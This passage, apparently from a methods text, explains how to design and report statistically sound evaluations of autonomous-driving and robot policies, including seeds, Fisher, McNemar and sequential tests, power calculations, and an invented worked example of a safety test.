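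In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained each of five algorithms 100 times on a set of 26 Atari games. Published comparisons typically used 3 to 10 runs, but Agarwal and colleagues found that reliable median scores took 50 to 100, more than most projects can run. That number applies to the median over these games and doesn't carry over directly to driving. An average over the middle half of the scores needed far fewer runs. They recommend reporting an interval instead of a single score, and warn that intervals from resampling only three runs are too narrow. They also point out that fixing the random seed may not reproduce a run, because calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly.

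Khanzada and Kwon applied this lesson to CARLA. They trained every method with five seeds, calculated one success rate per trained copy, and treated the copy as the independent unit. Their interval is

$$\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average over the copies, $s$ their standard deviation and $n$ their number. The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 for five copies instead of the usual 1.96, because five values give only a rough idea of the spread. In the harder test town, their new method averaged 36.6% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, which gives an interval from 30.5% to 42.7%.

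The baseline that succeeded on only two routes averaged 29.5% across all six, with an interval from 27.6% to 31.4%. That is narrower than the interval for 300 independent episodes, which would extend about 5 points either way. The five copies faced the same six routes and mostly succeeded or failed on the same ones, so their averages were very close. The interval describes how another copy of this baseline would probably do on these routes. To estimate how it would do on new routes in a similar town, each route has to count as one observation. The same formula applied to the six route averages then gives an interval from 0% to about 76%.

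The study's results for the new method in this town are inconsistent. Its success rates on the six routes average 43%, but the reported rate for the town as a whole is 36.6%. For all the other methods, in both towns, the two figures agree to within 1.5 points. The gap is almost as large as the method's reported lead of 7.1 points over the baseline, and an uneven draw of routes is unlikely to explain it.

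Training and testing both take time, so researchers have to decide how to divide their effort between them. Suppose trained copies of one method have true collision rates averaging 24%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one copy drives 300 variations, its own rate can be estimated with a typical error of about 2.5 points, but the error for the method's average is about 10 points. If five copies drive 60 new variations each, the error for the method's average falls to about 5 points with the same number of episodes. The report should then list every copy's result. Five copies give only a rough estimate of the spread. For example, an observed standard deviation of 4.9 points is compatible with a true one from about 3 to 14.

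### Separate seeds for training and testing

A seed can also change the test world while the policy stays the same. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-SAFE*, tested AI models that steer a delivery agent through a simulated city from camera images and text. The city keeps moving while the model decides. For four of the models, they ran eight fixed routes with three environment seeds, which changed the pedestrians and other moving obstacles, as well as the traffic's response to violations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 21.9 collisions per episode, with a standard deviation of 2.2 between seeds, and a DeepSeek model averaged 55.1 with a standard deviation of 19.3. (One long contact can count several times, which partly explains the high numbers.)

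With only three seeds, the multiplier $t$ is 4.3. The 95% interval runs from about 16 to 27 collisions for Sol, and from 7 to 103 for the DeepSeek model. Three seeds are enough to show that some models' results are unstable, but not to estimate those models' averages. In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained their own policies and tested them with two environment seeds, which can't show how much the results would change if they trained the policies again.

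Using one seed for both training and testing makes it impossible to tell the two sources apart. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *DriveDNA*, found this error in their own work on human driving styles. They had built a model that predicts how a driver will accelerate and steer, and measured how much its predictions improved when it also received a sample of that person's earlier driving. At first, a single seed controlled both the randomness in training and the choice of drives for the evaluation. Three seeds gave improvements of 1.16, 0.05 and 0.67 nats. (An improvement of 1 nat means that the model assigned about 2.7 times as much probability to what the driver actually did.)

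Rerunning the same three training seeds with a fixed set of evaluation drives gave improvements of 0.07, 0.07 and 0.17. The average improvement fell from 0.63 to 0.10, and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.56 to 0.06. The choice of drives had therefore produced nearly all of the apparent variation between training runs and most of the apparent benefit.

Their benchmark now keeps the evaluation data fixed, so the seed affects only training. This solves the problem for comparisons between training runs, but the 0.07 figure also depends on which drives were chosen. The original results show that other choices can give very different answers, and results from a fixed test set don't show that uncertainty.

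A better remedy is to use separate seeds and run every trained copy on several test sets. In this invented example, three copies each drive three sets of variations:

| Collision rate | Set A | Set B | Set C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 20% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Copy 2 | 22% | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| Copy 3 | 18% | 29% | 22% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | 25% | 25% |

The copies' averages differ by at most 4 points, and the test sets' averages differ by up to 10. If one seed had controlled both training and the test set, the results would have included only copy 1 on set A (20%), copy 2 on set B (31%) and copy 3 on set C (22%). Training would then have appeared to cause differences of up to 11 points.

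A driving test may need four random seeds: one for training, one for drawing the variations, one for the simulated traffic and, if the policy acts partly at random, one for its choices. Researchers can change one while holding the others fixed, so "five seeds" is unclear without a few more words, such as "five training seeds, each tested on the same 60 variations."

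## Comparing two policies on few episodes

Suppose a new policy has a collision in 2 of 10 episodes and the baseline in 5 of 10. This is weak evidence that the new policy is safer, because if the two were equally safe and had seven collisions between them, the collisions would split at least this unevenly about 35% of the time.

That figure comes from Fisher's exact test. If the choice of policy makes no difference, the seven collisions could fall on any 7 of the 20 episodes with equal probability. The probability that exactly $k$ of them fall on the new policy is then

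$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{7-k}}{\binom{20}{7}}$$

For $k=2$ this is 14.6%. Adding the probabilities for 1 and 0 gives 17.5%, and including the splits that are just as uneven in the other direction doubles it to 35%, which is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

With ten episodes each, only a very large gap gets there:

| Collisions of the safer policy | Collisions the other policy must have for p < 0.05 |
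|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or more |
| 1 | 7 or more |
| 2 | 8 or more |
| 3 | 9 or more |
| 4 or 5 | 10 |

A policy with no collisions therefore beats the baseline only if the baseline has at least five collisions when each policy runs up to 24 episodes, or at least six when each runs 25 or more. A baseline that collides in 5% of variations would need about 120 episodes, on average, to have six collisions.

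Fisher's test is conservative in small samples. If two policies both have a true collision rate of 50%, comparing them on ten episodes each at the 5% significance level gives a significant result only 1.3% of the time. Barnard's test is less conservative because it does not treat the total number of collisions as fixed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a powerful test for such comparisons. For 0 collisions against 4, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.087 and Barnard's gives 0.042. Either test is defensible, so researchers have to choose one before they see the data.

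### Pairing the episodes

Both tests assume the two sets of episodes are unrelated. If both policies drive the same variations, researchers can compare their results on each one, which often takes fewer episodes.

The two cars in the earlier example travel at 50 km/h, brake after 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, and need 14.8 and 19.0 metres to stop. Suppose researchers draw 24 distances at random between 12 and 24 metres, and 6 are below 14.8 metres, 8 are between 14.8 and 19.0, and 10 are above 19.0.

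| | Slower car collides | Slower car avoids the child |
|---|---|---|
| **Quicker car collides** | 6 | 0 |
| **Quicker car avoids the child** | 8 | 10 |

In 16 of the variations the cars have the same outcome, which is no help in telling them apart. The exact McNemar test uses only the other eight. If the cars were equally safe, each of these would be as likely to favour one car as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ variations in which only the first car collides, $c$ in which only the second does, and $m=b+c$, the p-value is

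$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{m}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^m$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. Eight out of eight gives $2/256$, or 0.008. Fisher's test on the same totals, 6 collisions in 24 against 14 in 24, gives 0.039. Five differences that all favour one policy give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a paired test with fewer than six differences can't be significant at all.

Pairing helps here because the two policies tend to collide on the same variations. Suppose the totals were again 6 and 14, but one policy brakes late and the other steers badly, and they never fail on the same variation. Then only one policy would collide in each of 20 pairs, 6 times for one and 14 for the other, and the paired test would give a p-value of 0.12. Researchers can't switch back to Fisher's test just to get 0.039, because the episodes were paired and the paired test is the right one.

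The benefit of a shared start also shrinks if the policies' own actions make their episodes diverge, though the comparison is still valid. Releasing the hazard at a set distance from the car, as recommended earlier, limits the problem. So do short episodes and a separate random number stream for each road user. Mallak and Maalouf, for example, compared their driving models episode by episode on shared routes and seeds, with 100 episodes per configuration, each lasting less than seven seconds. Researchers must not drop the pairs that diverged, because a policy that slows down early is more likely to produce them.

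McNemar's test ignores impact speed, which matters a great deal in an ethical test. In the six variations where both cars hit the child, the quicker car always did so at a lower speed. At 12 metres, it hits at 24 km/h and the other car at 38 km/h. If researchers count which car had the lower impact speed, treating no collision as zero, the quicker car does better in all 14 variations where the speeds differ, and the p-value falls to 0.0001.

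### How many episodes a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For two unpaired collision rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the usual approximation for the number of episodes per policy is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from a power of 80%.

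| True collision rates | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 39 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Even if the true rates in the opening example were 20% and 50%, the test would need about four times as many episodes as the ten in that example. The second and third rows have the same gap, but the row with rates closer to 50% requires more episodes because those rates vary more from sample to sample. Fisher's test needs somewhat more episodes than the table shows, about 219 for 10% against 20%.

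Pairing can reduce the number of episodes needed. The two cars above have collision rates of 24% and 58%, for which the formula gives 31 episodes per car. Whenever their outcomes differ on a shared variation, the same car collides, so 22 shared variations give an 83% chance of seeing the six differences that McNemar's test requires.

The calculation requires a guess at each policy's true rate. It is best to choose rates that differ by the smallest gap that would matter in practice, because a gap measured in a small pilot may be far from the true one.

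For a claim about a training method, the number of training runs also limits statistical power. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran each of eight standard learning algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks. They used the results as ground truth and drew 1,000 small samples of each size from them. When all tasks were weighted equally, bootstrap intervals were reliable only with about 100 or more runs of each algorithm on each task, which is close to what Agarwal and colleagues found for Atari games. A comparison of driving methods with only a few training runs will therefore usually have low power, however many episodes it uses.

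### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

Low power hides real differences and makes those that reach significance look too large. Suppose two policies have true collision rates of 10% and 20%, and researchers run ten episodes with each. Fisher's test gives a significant result in only about 1.2% of such comparisons. The smallest significant gap is five collisions, so every significant result shows a gap of at least 50 percentage points, five times the true one. Barnard's test would lower the minimum to 40 points, still four times the true gap.

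A significant result can still favor the worse policy. If the true rates are 60% and 70%, about 2.2% of ten-episode tests are significant, and the worse policy comes out ahead in roughly one in 14 of those.

If journals and conferences mainly publish significant results, the published gaps from small tests will be too large, even if everyone calculated correctly. A team that then plans a replication around a published result of 10% against 60% would calculate that it needs 14 episodes per policy, when it would need 199 to detect the true gap of 10 points.

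### False winners

Researchers can also find a difference that does not exist, and the chance of this grows with the number of comparisons. Measuring four things in each of three scenarios gives 12 comparisons. If the policies are equally good and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the measures are related. Researchers sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The third p-value exceeds its threshold, so only the first two results are significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction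 compares all four p-values with 0.0125, and only the first result would be significant.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes differences harder to detect in a small test. With 12 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0042. In a McNemar test, that takes nine differences that all go the same way, instead of the six needed without correction. It is usually better to name one main comparison in advance and call the rest exploratory.

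Researchers need to correct for multiple tests if they want to claim an improvement in whichever scenario shows one, but not if they claim only that the policy is safer in all three scenarios and require p < 0.05 in each. If the policy is in fact no safer in one of them, they will make that claim only if the test for that scenario gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. Snyder and colleagues were stricter than necessary when testing whether one robot policy was better on all three tasks in a set. They tested each task at 1% and reported a combined level of 3%, but testing each at 3% would have given the same guarantee.

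The choice of checkpoint can make the wrong policy look better even before any statistical test. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved partway through training, and a single run may produce dozens. Reporting only the one that does best on the test set makes the policy look better than it is, just as reporting the best of many settings does. If ten checkpoints all have a true collision rate of 30% and each drives 20 independent variations, the lowest observed rate will be 15% or less about two times in three. The effect is smaller if the checkpoints behave alike or share the same variations, but the bias is always toward a lower collision rate.

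As with settings, the remedy is to choose the checkpoint on a separate selection set. Mallak and Maalouf, who also applied Holm's correction, used validation errors to decide when to stop training. Another option is to fix the length of training in advance and test the final checkpoint.

Stopping the test once one policy is ahead is harder to notice, because the final report may look exactly like that of a test planned at that size. A team runs ten episodes with each policy, sees a promising gap that isn't significant, runs ten more, and checks again. In a standard large-sample test, checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Checking at ten points raises it to about 19%.

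### Stopping early by a rule

Sequential tests let researchers look at the results after every trial without raising the false-positive rate. The two described here come from research on robot arms, where people have to reset towels and cups by hand between trials.

STEP, the method that Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2025, is for outcomes that are either a success or a failure. Nearly all of the work happens before the first trial:

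1. The researchers fix the highest false-positive rate they will accept, say 5%, and the largest number of trials they could run with each policy, say 50.
2. They divide the 5% over the trials as a risk budget. An even division allows 0.1 percentage points per trial, so after ten trials the test may have used up at most 1 point.
3. For each trial number, a program lists every possible pair of success counts. It calculates how likely each pair would be if the two policies were equally good, and repeats this for many success rates, because the true rate is unknown.
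4. The program marks as many of these pairs as it can as "stop, the new policy is better", starting with trial 1, without exceeding the budget so far at any of those rates. A mirror image of the same calculation gives the pairs for "stop, the new policy is worse".
5. During the test, the researchers look up the current counts after each trial. They stop if the counts are on either list and otherwise continue. If they reach 50 trials without a decision, the result is undecided.

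Ordinary repeated testing has no such budget. In the paper's simulations, rerunning Barnard's test after every trial exceeded the 5% limit, while STEP stayed within it.

They also applied the method to real robots, comparing either two policies or one policy under two sets of conditions:

| Task | Observed success rates | Cap per policy | STEP stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 trials |
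| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 trials |
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 500 | 23 trials |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |

Raising the cap from 50 to 500 added only four trials on the towel task, so researchers can set a high cap. The carrot result is a reason not to expect a clever method to make up for a small test. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a decision would have required a cap of about 500 if the true rates were 59% and 68%, which is close to the 448 that the power formula above gives for an ordinary test.

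STEP's reported saving of "up to 32%" is relative to other sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy in total, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods. The fixed-size design had 1,500, but much of that difference comes from the easiest task, which STEP settled in 36 trials instead of 500.

STEP assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution. The towel trials fit this only loosely. They used five starting positions ten times each, so the result is mainly about those five positions. The assumption is easier to meet in a driving simulator, because a program can draw a new variation for every trial. Running a grid in order from easy to hard would violate the assumption, and a policy that is better on easy variations but worse on hard ones could be judged the better policy before any hard ones were run.

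### Graded outcomes

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces N-SCORE, a follow-up that accepts any score between 0 and 1 and can therefore account for impact speed. For the child scenario, the score might be 1 minus the impact speed divided by 50 km/h, so that avoiding the child scores 1 and hitting the child at 50 km/h scores 0.

The method keeps a running total of evidence $X$, which starts at 1. After each trial, with scores $r_1$ for the new policy and $r_0$ for the baseline, the total becomes

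$$X \leftarrow \big(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\big)\,X$$

and the test stops in favour of the new policy as soon as $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$. For a false-positive rate $\alpha$ of 5%, that is 20. The setting $\xi$, between 0 and 1, determines how much a single trial can change the total.

The comparison works like a bet on the new policy. With $\xi=0.5$, a trial in which the new policy scores 1 and the baseline scores 0 multiplies the total by 1.5, and eight such trials in a row raise it from 1 to 25.6. A tie leaves the total unchanged, and the opposite result halves it. One complete win and one complete loss together multiply it by 0.75, so the total tends to shrink if the new policy wins only half of the untied trials. With $\xi=0.9$, the total passes 20 after five straight wins, but one complete loss then removes 90% of it.

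If the new policy is no better on average, the bet has no advantage, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 to 1 in 20. This limit holds however many trials are run, so researchers can check the total after every trial. They may also adjust $\xi$ as they go, provided they set it from earlier trials only. N-SCORE uses the value that would have made the total grow fastest on the scores so far.

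Graded scores provide evidence even from trials that a yes-or-no test would count as ties. When the child appears at 12 metres, both cars collide, one at 24 km/h, scoring 0.52, and the other at 38 km/h, scoring 0.24. With $\xi=0.5$, this difference increases the total by 14%.

The rule also works for paired driving tests, because its guarantee depends only on the average difference between the two policies' scores. The published proof assumes the scores are independent, but the average difference equals the difference of the averages even when they are not. Both policies can therefore face the same variation in each trial, as long as the variation is drawn afresh for each trial.

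Snyder and colleagues report that N-SCORE needs up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. On five simulated robot tasks, a fixed-size test with 200 trials per policy on each task would take 2,000 trials, and N-SCORE needed 598. It used 400 of those on one task where it never reached a decision. On the same tasks, STEP needed 1,280 trials using only success or failure as the outcome, while an earlier betting method with the same graded scores as N-SCORE needed 604, so the graded scores made most of the difference. The reduction was smaller on real robots, where N-SCORE needed 286 trials instead of 500, slightly more than the earlier method's 260. N-SCORE was clearly faster in some harder comparisons. For instance, it decided one between two learning algorithms in 267 trials instead of 677.

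The proof of the paper's main theorem shows that if the new policy is no better, the chance of declaring a win is at most 5%. The theorem's wording suggests a stronger claim, that after a win, the probability that the new policy is no better is at most 5%. That probability can be much higher. Suppose 10 of every 100 new policies are better and the test detects half of them. That gives 5 true wins, while the other 90 policies could produce up to 4.5 false ones, so nearly half of the announced wins could be wrong. Ordinary p-values can be misread in the same way.

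For driving tests, these methods are most useful when each episode takes a lot of time or money, as on a track or in a slow, detailed simulator. When episodes are quick and cheap, it makes sense to run the whole planned set. A test that stops after eight trials has identified which policy is better on average, but it has had little chance to record a rare severe collision. The measured gap between the policies when the test stops also tends to be larger than the true gap, because a test is most likely to stop when luck has favoured the winner.

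### Two driving comparisons from November 2026

Published driving comparisons have started to report this kind of uncertainty. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MOVER*, added a component to an existing driving model to help it use evidence that changes little over time, such as a waiting pedestrian. They trained it with three seeds and drove each copy through the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. One control was the same model with extra training but without the component. The other had the component but gave every part of the scene equal weight. Li and colleagues matched the runs by seed and calculated an interval from the three differences:

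| MOVER's lead over | Measure | Three seeds | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Driving score | 0.36, 0.35, 1.10 | 0.60 | −0.47 to 1.67 |
| Equal weights | Success rate, points | 0.91, 0.46, 2.27 | 1.21 | −1.13 to 3.55 |
| Extra training only | Driving score | 0.66, 0.71, 1.44 | 0.94 | −0.15 to 2.02 |
| Extra training only | Success rate, points | 1.36, 1.37, 2.27 | 1.67 | 0.37 to 2.97 |

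MOVER is ahead in all 12 differences, but only the last interval excludes zero, with a p-value of about 0.03. Holm's correction for four comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125, so this difference is not significant after correction. The interval also assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which three values are too few to check. Without that assumption, the smallest p-value three pairs can give is 0.25. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the gain is "consistent in sign but not statistically resolved".

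The comparison provides even less evidence about safety. Li and colleagues recorded infractions for only one of the MOVER copies and for neither control. They also report collision counts from a separate open-loop test, in which the planned path overlapped another road user 18 times with MOVER and 29 times with equal weights, out of 15,357 checks each. The precision of this 38% reduction depends on the 47 collisions rather than the number of checks, and the p-value is 0.14. Even that p-value is optimistic, since one bad plan can count as up to three collisions.

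In *TrajWAM*, Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues (2026) treated the routes as the sample, whereas Li and colleagues treated the seeds as the sample. Their driving model learns to predict how the scene will change as well as where to drive, and the baseline had the same amount of extra training on driving alone. With two seeds and 120 shared routes, the new model led by 5.55 driving-score points, with an interval from 3.62 to 7.50. They resampled the routes but kept the trained copies fixed, so, as they note, the interval applies only to those copies. The leads for the two seeds were 6.05 and 5.05, and treating the seeds as the sample would give an interval from −0.8 to 11.9. The route-based interval is good evidence that these copies of the model drive better than their baselines. Two seeds are too few to show that the training method is better, although the lead is large enough to be worth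 testing with more seeds.

Their result also depends on the measure. The success rate rose by 4.2 points, but the interval for that increase, −0.8 to 9.2, includes zero. Recording only success or failure on each route is coarser than giving a graded score, so the same 120 routes leave more uncertainty.

### Intervals or significance tests

Many statisticians prefer to report the size of a difference with an interval rather than just whether it is significant. For the opening example, a common method that combines the two Wilson intervals puts the baseline's collision rate between 11 percentage points lower and 60 points higher than the new policy's. This interval shows that the test has hardly narrowed the range of possible differences, whereas "not significant" would suggest that the policies are much the same.

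A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 10,000 episodes per policy, collision rates of 10% and 11% differ significantly, but that doesn't settle whether a reduction of one percentage point justifies a slower or less comfortable ride. A p-value combines the size of the difference and the number of episodes into one number, while an interval shows how large the difference is likely to be and how precisely it was estimated.

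Defenders of significance tests reply that somebody has to decide which policy to use. A threshold fixed in advance limits how often that decision will rest on luck, whereas an author who reports only an interval can emphasize whichever end looks better. Intervals also share the other problems of tests. Picking the best of 12 intervals is as misleading as picking the smallest of 12 p-values, and the intervals from tests that happened to reach significance are centred on exaggerated differences between the policies.

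Both arguments are sound. A significance threshold makes sense for the one comparison named in advance, and every comparison should have a confidence interval. In a safety test, the interval matters most when the result is not significant. If a new policy has four collisions in ten episodes and the baseline has one in ten, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.30, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant increase in collisions" even though the new policy had four times as many.

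To show that a policy is no worse than another, researchers must set the largest increase in collision rate they would accept, such as 5 percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below it. If both policies truly collide in 10% of variations, researchers need about 565 unpaired episodes per policy for an 80% chance of showing this. A small test has far fewer episodes, so researchers should not use one to claim that two policies are equally safe.

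Researchers with only 30 episodes may do better to investigate why a policy behaves as it does than which of two policies performs better. Jordan and colleagues argue that benchmark contests can show that a method works but not why, and that small controlled experiments should accompany them. By their count, 91% of the empirical reinforcement-learning papers at a major 2022 conference measured performance, while only about 35% of the papers they surveyed included such controlled experiments. Rerunning a variation without the child or the cyclist, as suggested earlier, is one such experiment, and it takes only two episodes in a deterministic simulator.

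## A small evaluation designed and reported from start to finish

This section's evaluation is invented, including all its counts. A team has trained one copy of a policy with a reward that penalises injuries more heavily than other damage, and wants to know whether it protects people better than prompt braking. The test uses the same three hazards as Vakili and colleagues: a failed traffic signal, a cyclist who swerves into the lane and a child who runs out from behind a parked vehicle. The baseline is the car from the earlier examples that travels at 50 km/h and brakes after 0.2 seconds, with an added rule for driving on once the road is clear. The policy and the baseline receive the same list of visible road users.

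### The pilot

The team first runs both programs through 10 variations of each scenario.

| | Baseline collides | Baseline avoids a collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned policy collides** | 3 | 1 |
| **Learned policy avoids a collision** | 6 | 20 |

The learned policy has a collision in 4 of 30 matched variations and the braking baseline in 9. Their outcomes differ in seven variations, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125. The team can report both counts and say that the difference could be due to chance. It can't claim that the learned policy reduces collisions by 56% (from 9 to 4), because the 95% interval for the gap of 16.7 percentage points runs from about 0 to 33.

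A pilot is useful for finding broken scripts and planning the main test. The team excludes the pilot's 30 variations from the final count because it has watched them and may have changed something in response.

### What to fix before the main test

Krishnamachari advises using a pilot to choose the sample size, together with the smallest improvement that would matter. For paired outcomes, the usual approximation for 80% power at the 5% level is

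$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\psi$ is the share of variations in which the two programs have different outcomes. The team decides that a 10-point difference would matter. In the pilot, $\psi$ was 7/30, which gives about 180 variations. But seven differences are a rough guide, and the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 41%. With 300 variations, the test has enough power as long as $\psi$ is below about 38%.

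Splitting the 300 evenly also gives each scenario 100 variations. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot arms, recommends at least 100 per task for claims about single tasks, which keeps the margin of error to at most about 10 percentage points.

The team writes its decisions in a dated file before running the main test:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Main claim | This trained copy has collisions in fewer variations than the baseline, with the three scenarios weighted equally |
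| Second claim, tested only if the first holds | The same is true in each scenario separately |
| Primary measure | Any contact between the car and another road user, whoever is at fault |
| Variations | 100 new ones per scenario, drawn uniformly from published ranges (for the child, 10 to 23 metres ahead) and saved in a file |
| Baselines | The braking program for the comparison; a car that never responds, to check that every variation contains a hazard |
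| Episode count | 300 per program, plus 30 without any hazard |
| Stopping rule | Nobody compares outcomes until every episode has run |
| Failed runs | Up to two reruns with the same seed; any episode still missing counts first as safe, then as a collision |
| Severe failure | Any impact above 40 km/h; the report describes each one |
| Test | Exact McNemar test at the 5% level |

Definitions need to be this specific because people disagree even about simple events. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two considered this a failure and one a success. They recommend that the behaviour's designer write the criteria and someone else do the scoring. In a simulated driving test, this separation matters mainly for ethical labels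 that need human judgment.

They also give a good reason to repeat some old runs at the end. One of their policies folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts. After the lab was reorganised, it failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions, a drop too large to attribute to chance. A software update could similarly change the results of a simulated test, so the team reruns ten pilot variations after the main test and checks that the outcomes match.

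Their advice leaves out how many trials to run, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, points out. The survey proposes 57 matched pairs for detecting a 20-point difference, the number the formula above gives if the policies disagree in 30% of trials. Few of the papers it covers come close to that number. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 don't report the number of trials, and the most common number per task or condition is ten.

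*LIBERO-MAX* (2026), another robot benchmark, is a good example of how to handle failed runs. It repaired broken scenes before the final scoring and then scored all 8,000 cases, including those in which the planned disturbance never occurred.

### The main test and its report

The learned policy collides in 40 of the 300 new variations, and the baseline collides in 90. Both collide in 30 variations, only the baseline in 60, only the learned policy in 10, and neither in 200. The gap is again 16.7 percentage points, but its 95% interval is now 11.5 to 21.8, and the p-value is below one in a million.

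| | Learned policy | Braking baseline | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variations with a collision** | 40 of 300 (13.3%; 9.9–17.6%) | 90 of 300 (30.0%; 25.1–35.4%) | 16.7 points (11.5 to 21.8) |
| Failed signal | 12 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 10 points (2 to 18) |
| Cyclist | 13 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 18 points (9 to 27) |
| Child | 15 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 22 points (13 to 31) |
| **First party in the collision** | | | |
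| Child | 14 | 34 | |
| Cyclist | 11 | 28 | |
| People in a crossing vehicle | 12 | 22 | |
| People in an oncoming vehicle | 2 | 0 | |
| People in the vehicle behind | 1 | 6 | |
| **Impact speed** | | | |
| Up to 20 km/h | 22 | 41 | |
| Above 20 and up to 40 km/h | 14 | 40 | |
| Above 40 km/h | 4 | 9 | |
| **Other outcomes** | | | |
| Near miss | 71 | 88 | |
| Left the road | 2 | 0 | |
| Stuck or timed out | 6 | 1 | |
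| Hard braking with no hazard | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 | |
| **Conditions** | | | |
| Hazard check | A car that never responds collides in 300 of 300 | | |
| Simulator failures | 3, all valid after one rerun | 2, both valid after one rerun | |
| Training runs | 1 trained, 1 tested (training seed 7) | No training | |
| Software | CARLA 0.9.16; policy version 2.1 | CARLA 0.9.16; baseline version 1.3 | |
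| Computing time per step | 60 ms; the simulator waits | 2 ms; the simulator waits | |

The p-values for the three scenarios are 0.03, 0.0003 and 0.00003, so the second claim also holds. The team can write, "On variations drawn from these ranges, this copy of the policy had fewer collisions than the braking baseline overall and in each scenario."

The severe failures make the result less comfortable:

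- In two variations, the child ran out while the policy was steering around a parked van. It didn't brake in time and hit the child at 46 and 48 km/h.
- In two others, it steered around the cyclist into the oncoming lane and hit a car, at relative speeds of 58 and 71 km/h.

The baseline avoided a collision in all four of these variations. Its nine severe impacts were all with crossing vehicles at the failed signal, and it never hit a child at more than 32 km/h. On the steeper of the two illustrative injury curves used earlier, a pedestrian has a 45% risk of serious injury at 48 km/h and 14% at 32 km/h. The learned policy hits far fewer children but can hit one much harder, in situations where braking alone would have prevented the collision. Two cases in 100 are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are enough reason to fix the policy before anyone relies on it. Krishnamachari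 recommends a short passage on where a method doesn't help, and the ten variations in which only the learned policy had a collision belong there.

The rows on software and timing can explain why others fail to reproduce a result. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* compared papers with their published code and found that for 8 of 63 papers, some part of the training objective had a different value in the code. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical AI* that a robot model called OpenVLA succeeded in 71% of trials in its usual 16-bit form and 58% in an 8-bit form. Its developers attribute the drop to slower computation in the 8-bit version. This is plausible because a robot that computes slowly acts on old information, but with 80 trials of each version, chance could also explain the drop.

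A simulator can hide this problem by pausing the world while the model computes, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) asks researchers to state whether theirs does. The simulator in this test does pause, so the learned policy's 60 milliseconds of computation don't affect its results. On a real road, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 0.8 metres in that time. For a car that can only brake, losing that distance would change the outcome in about 6% of the child variations.

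### If one scenario supplies the whole gain

Suppose other parameter ranges had produced the same totals in a different way:

| Scenario | Both collide | Only the baseline | Only the learned policy | Neither | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed signal | 12 | 5 | 5 | 78 | 0 points (−6 to 6) |
| Cyclist | 10 | 5 | 5 | 80 | 0 points (−6 to 6) |
| Child | 8 | 50 | 0 | 42 | 50 points (40 to 60) |

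The main comparison has the same p-value as before, but the second claim fails. The team should write that the policy is much safer than the baseline in the child scenario and that the test found no difference in the other two. It can't call the two programs equal in those scenarios, because either could still be safer by up to 6 points. "Safer in ethical scenarios" would be wrong, and the 16.7-point average describes none of the three scenarios. If four in five real hazards were swerving cyclists and the rest were split evenly between the other two scenarios, the average gain would be 5 points, compared with about 18 for the original results. The next step would be to find out why the policy does so well in the child scenario. It may have learned to slow down beside parked vehicles, which would be useful but has little to do with weighing one person's risk against another's.

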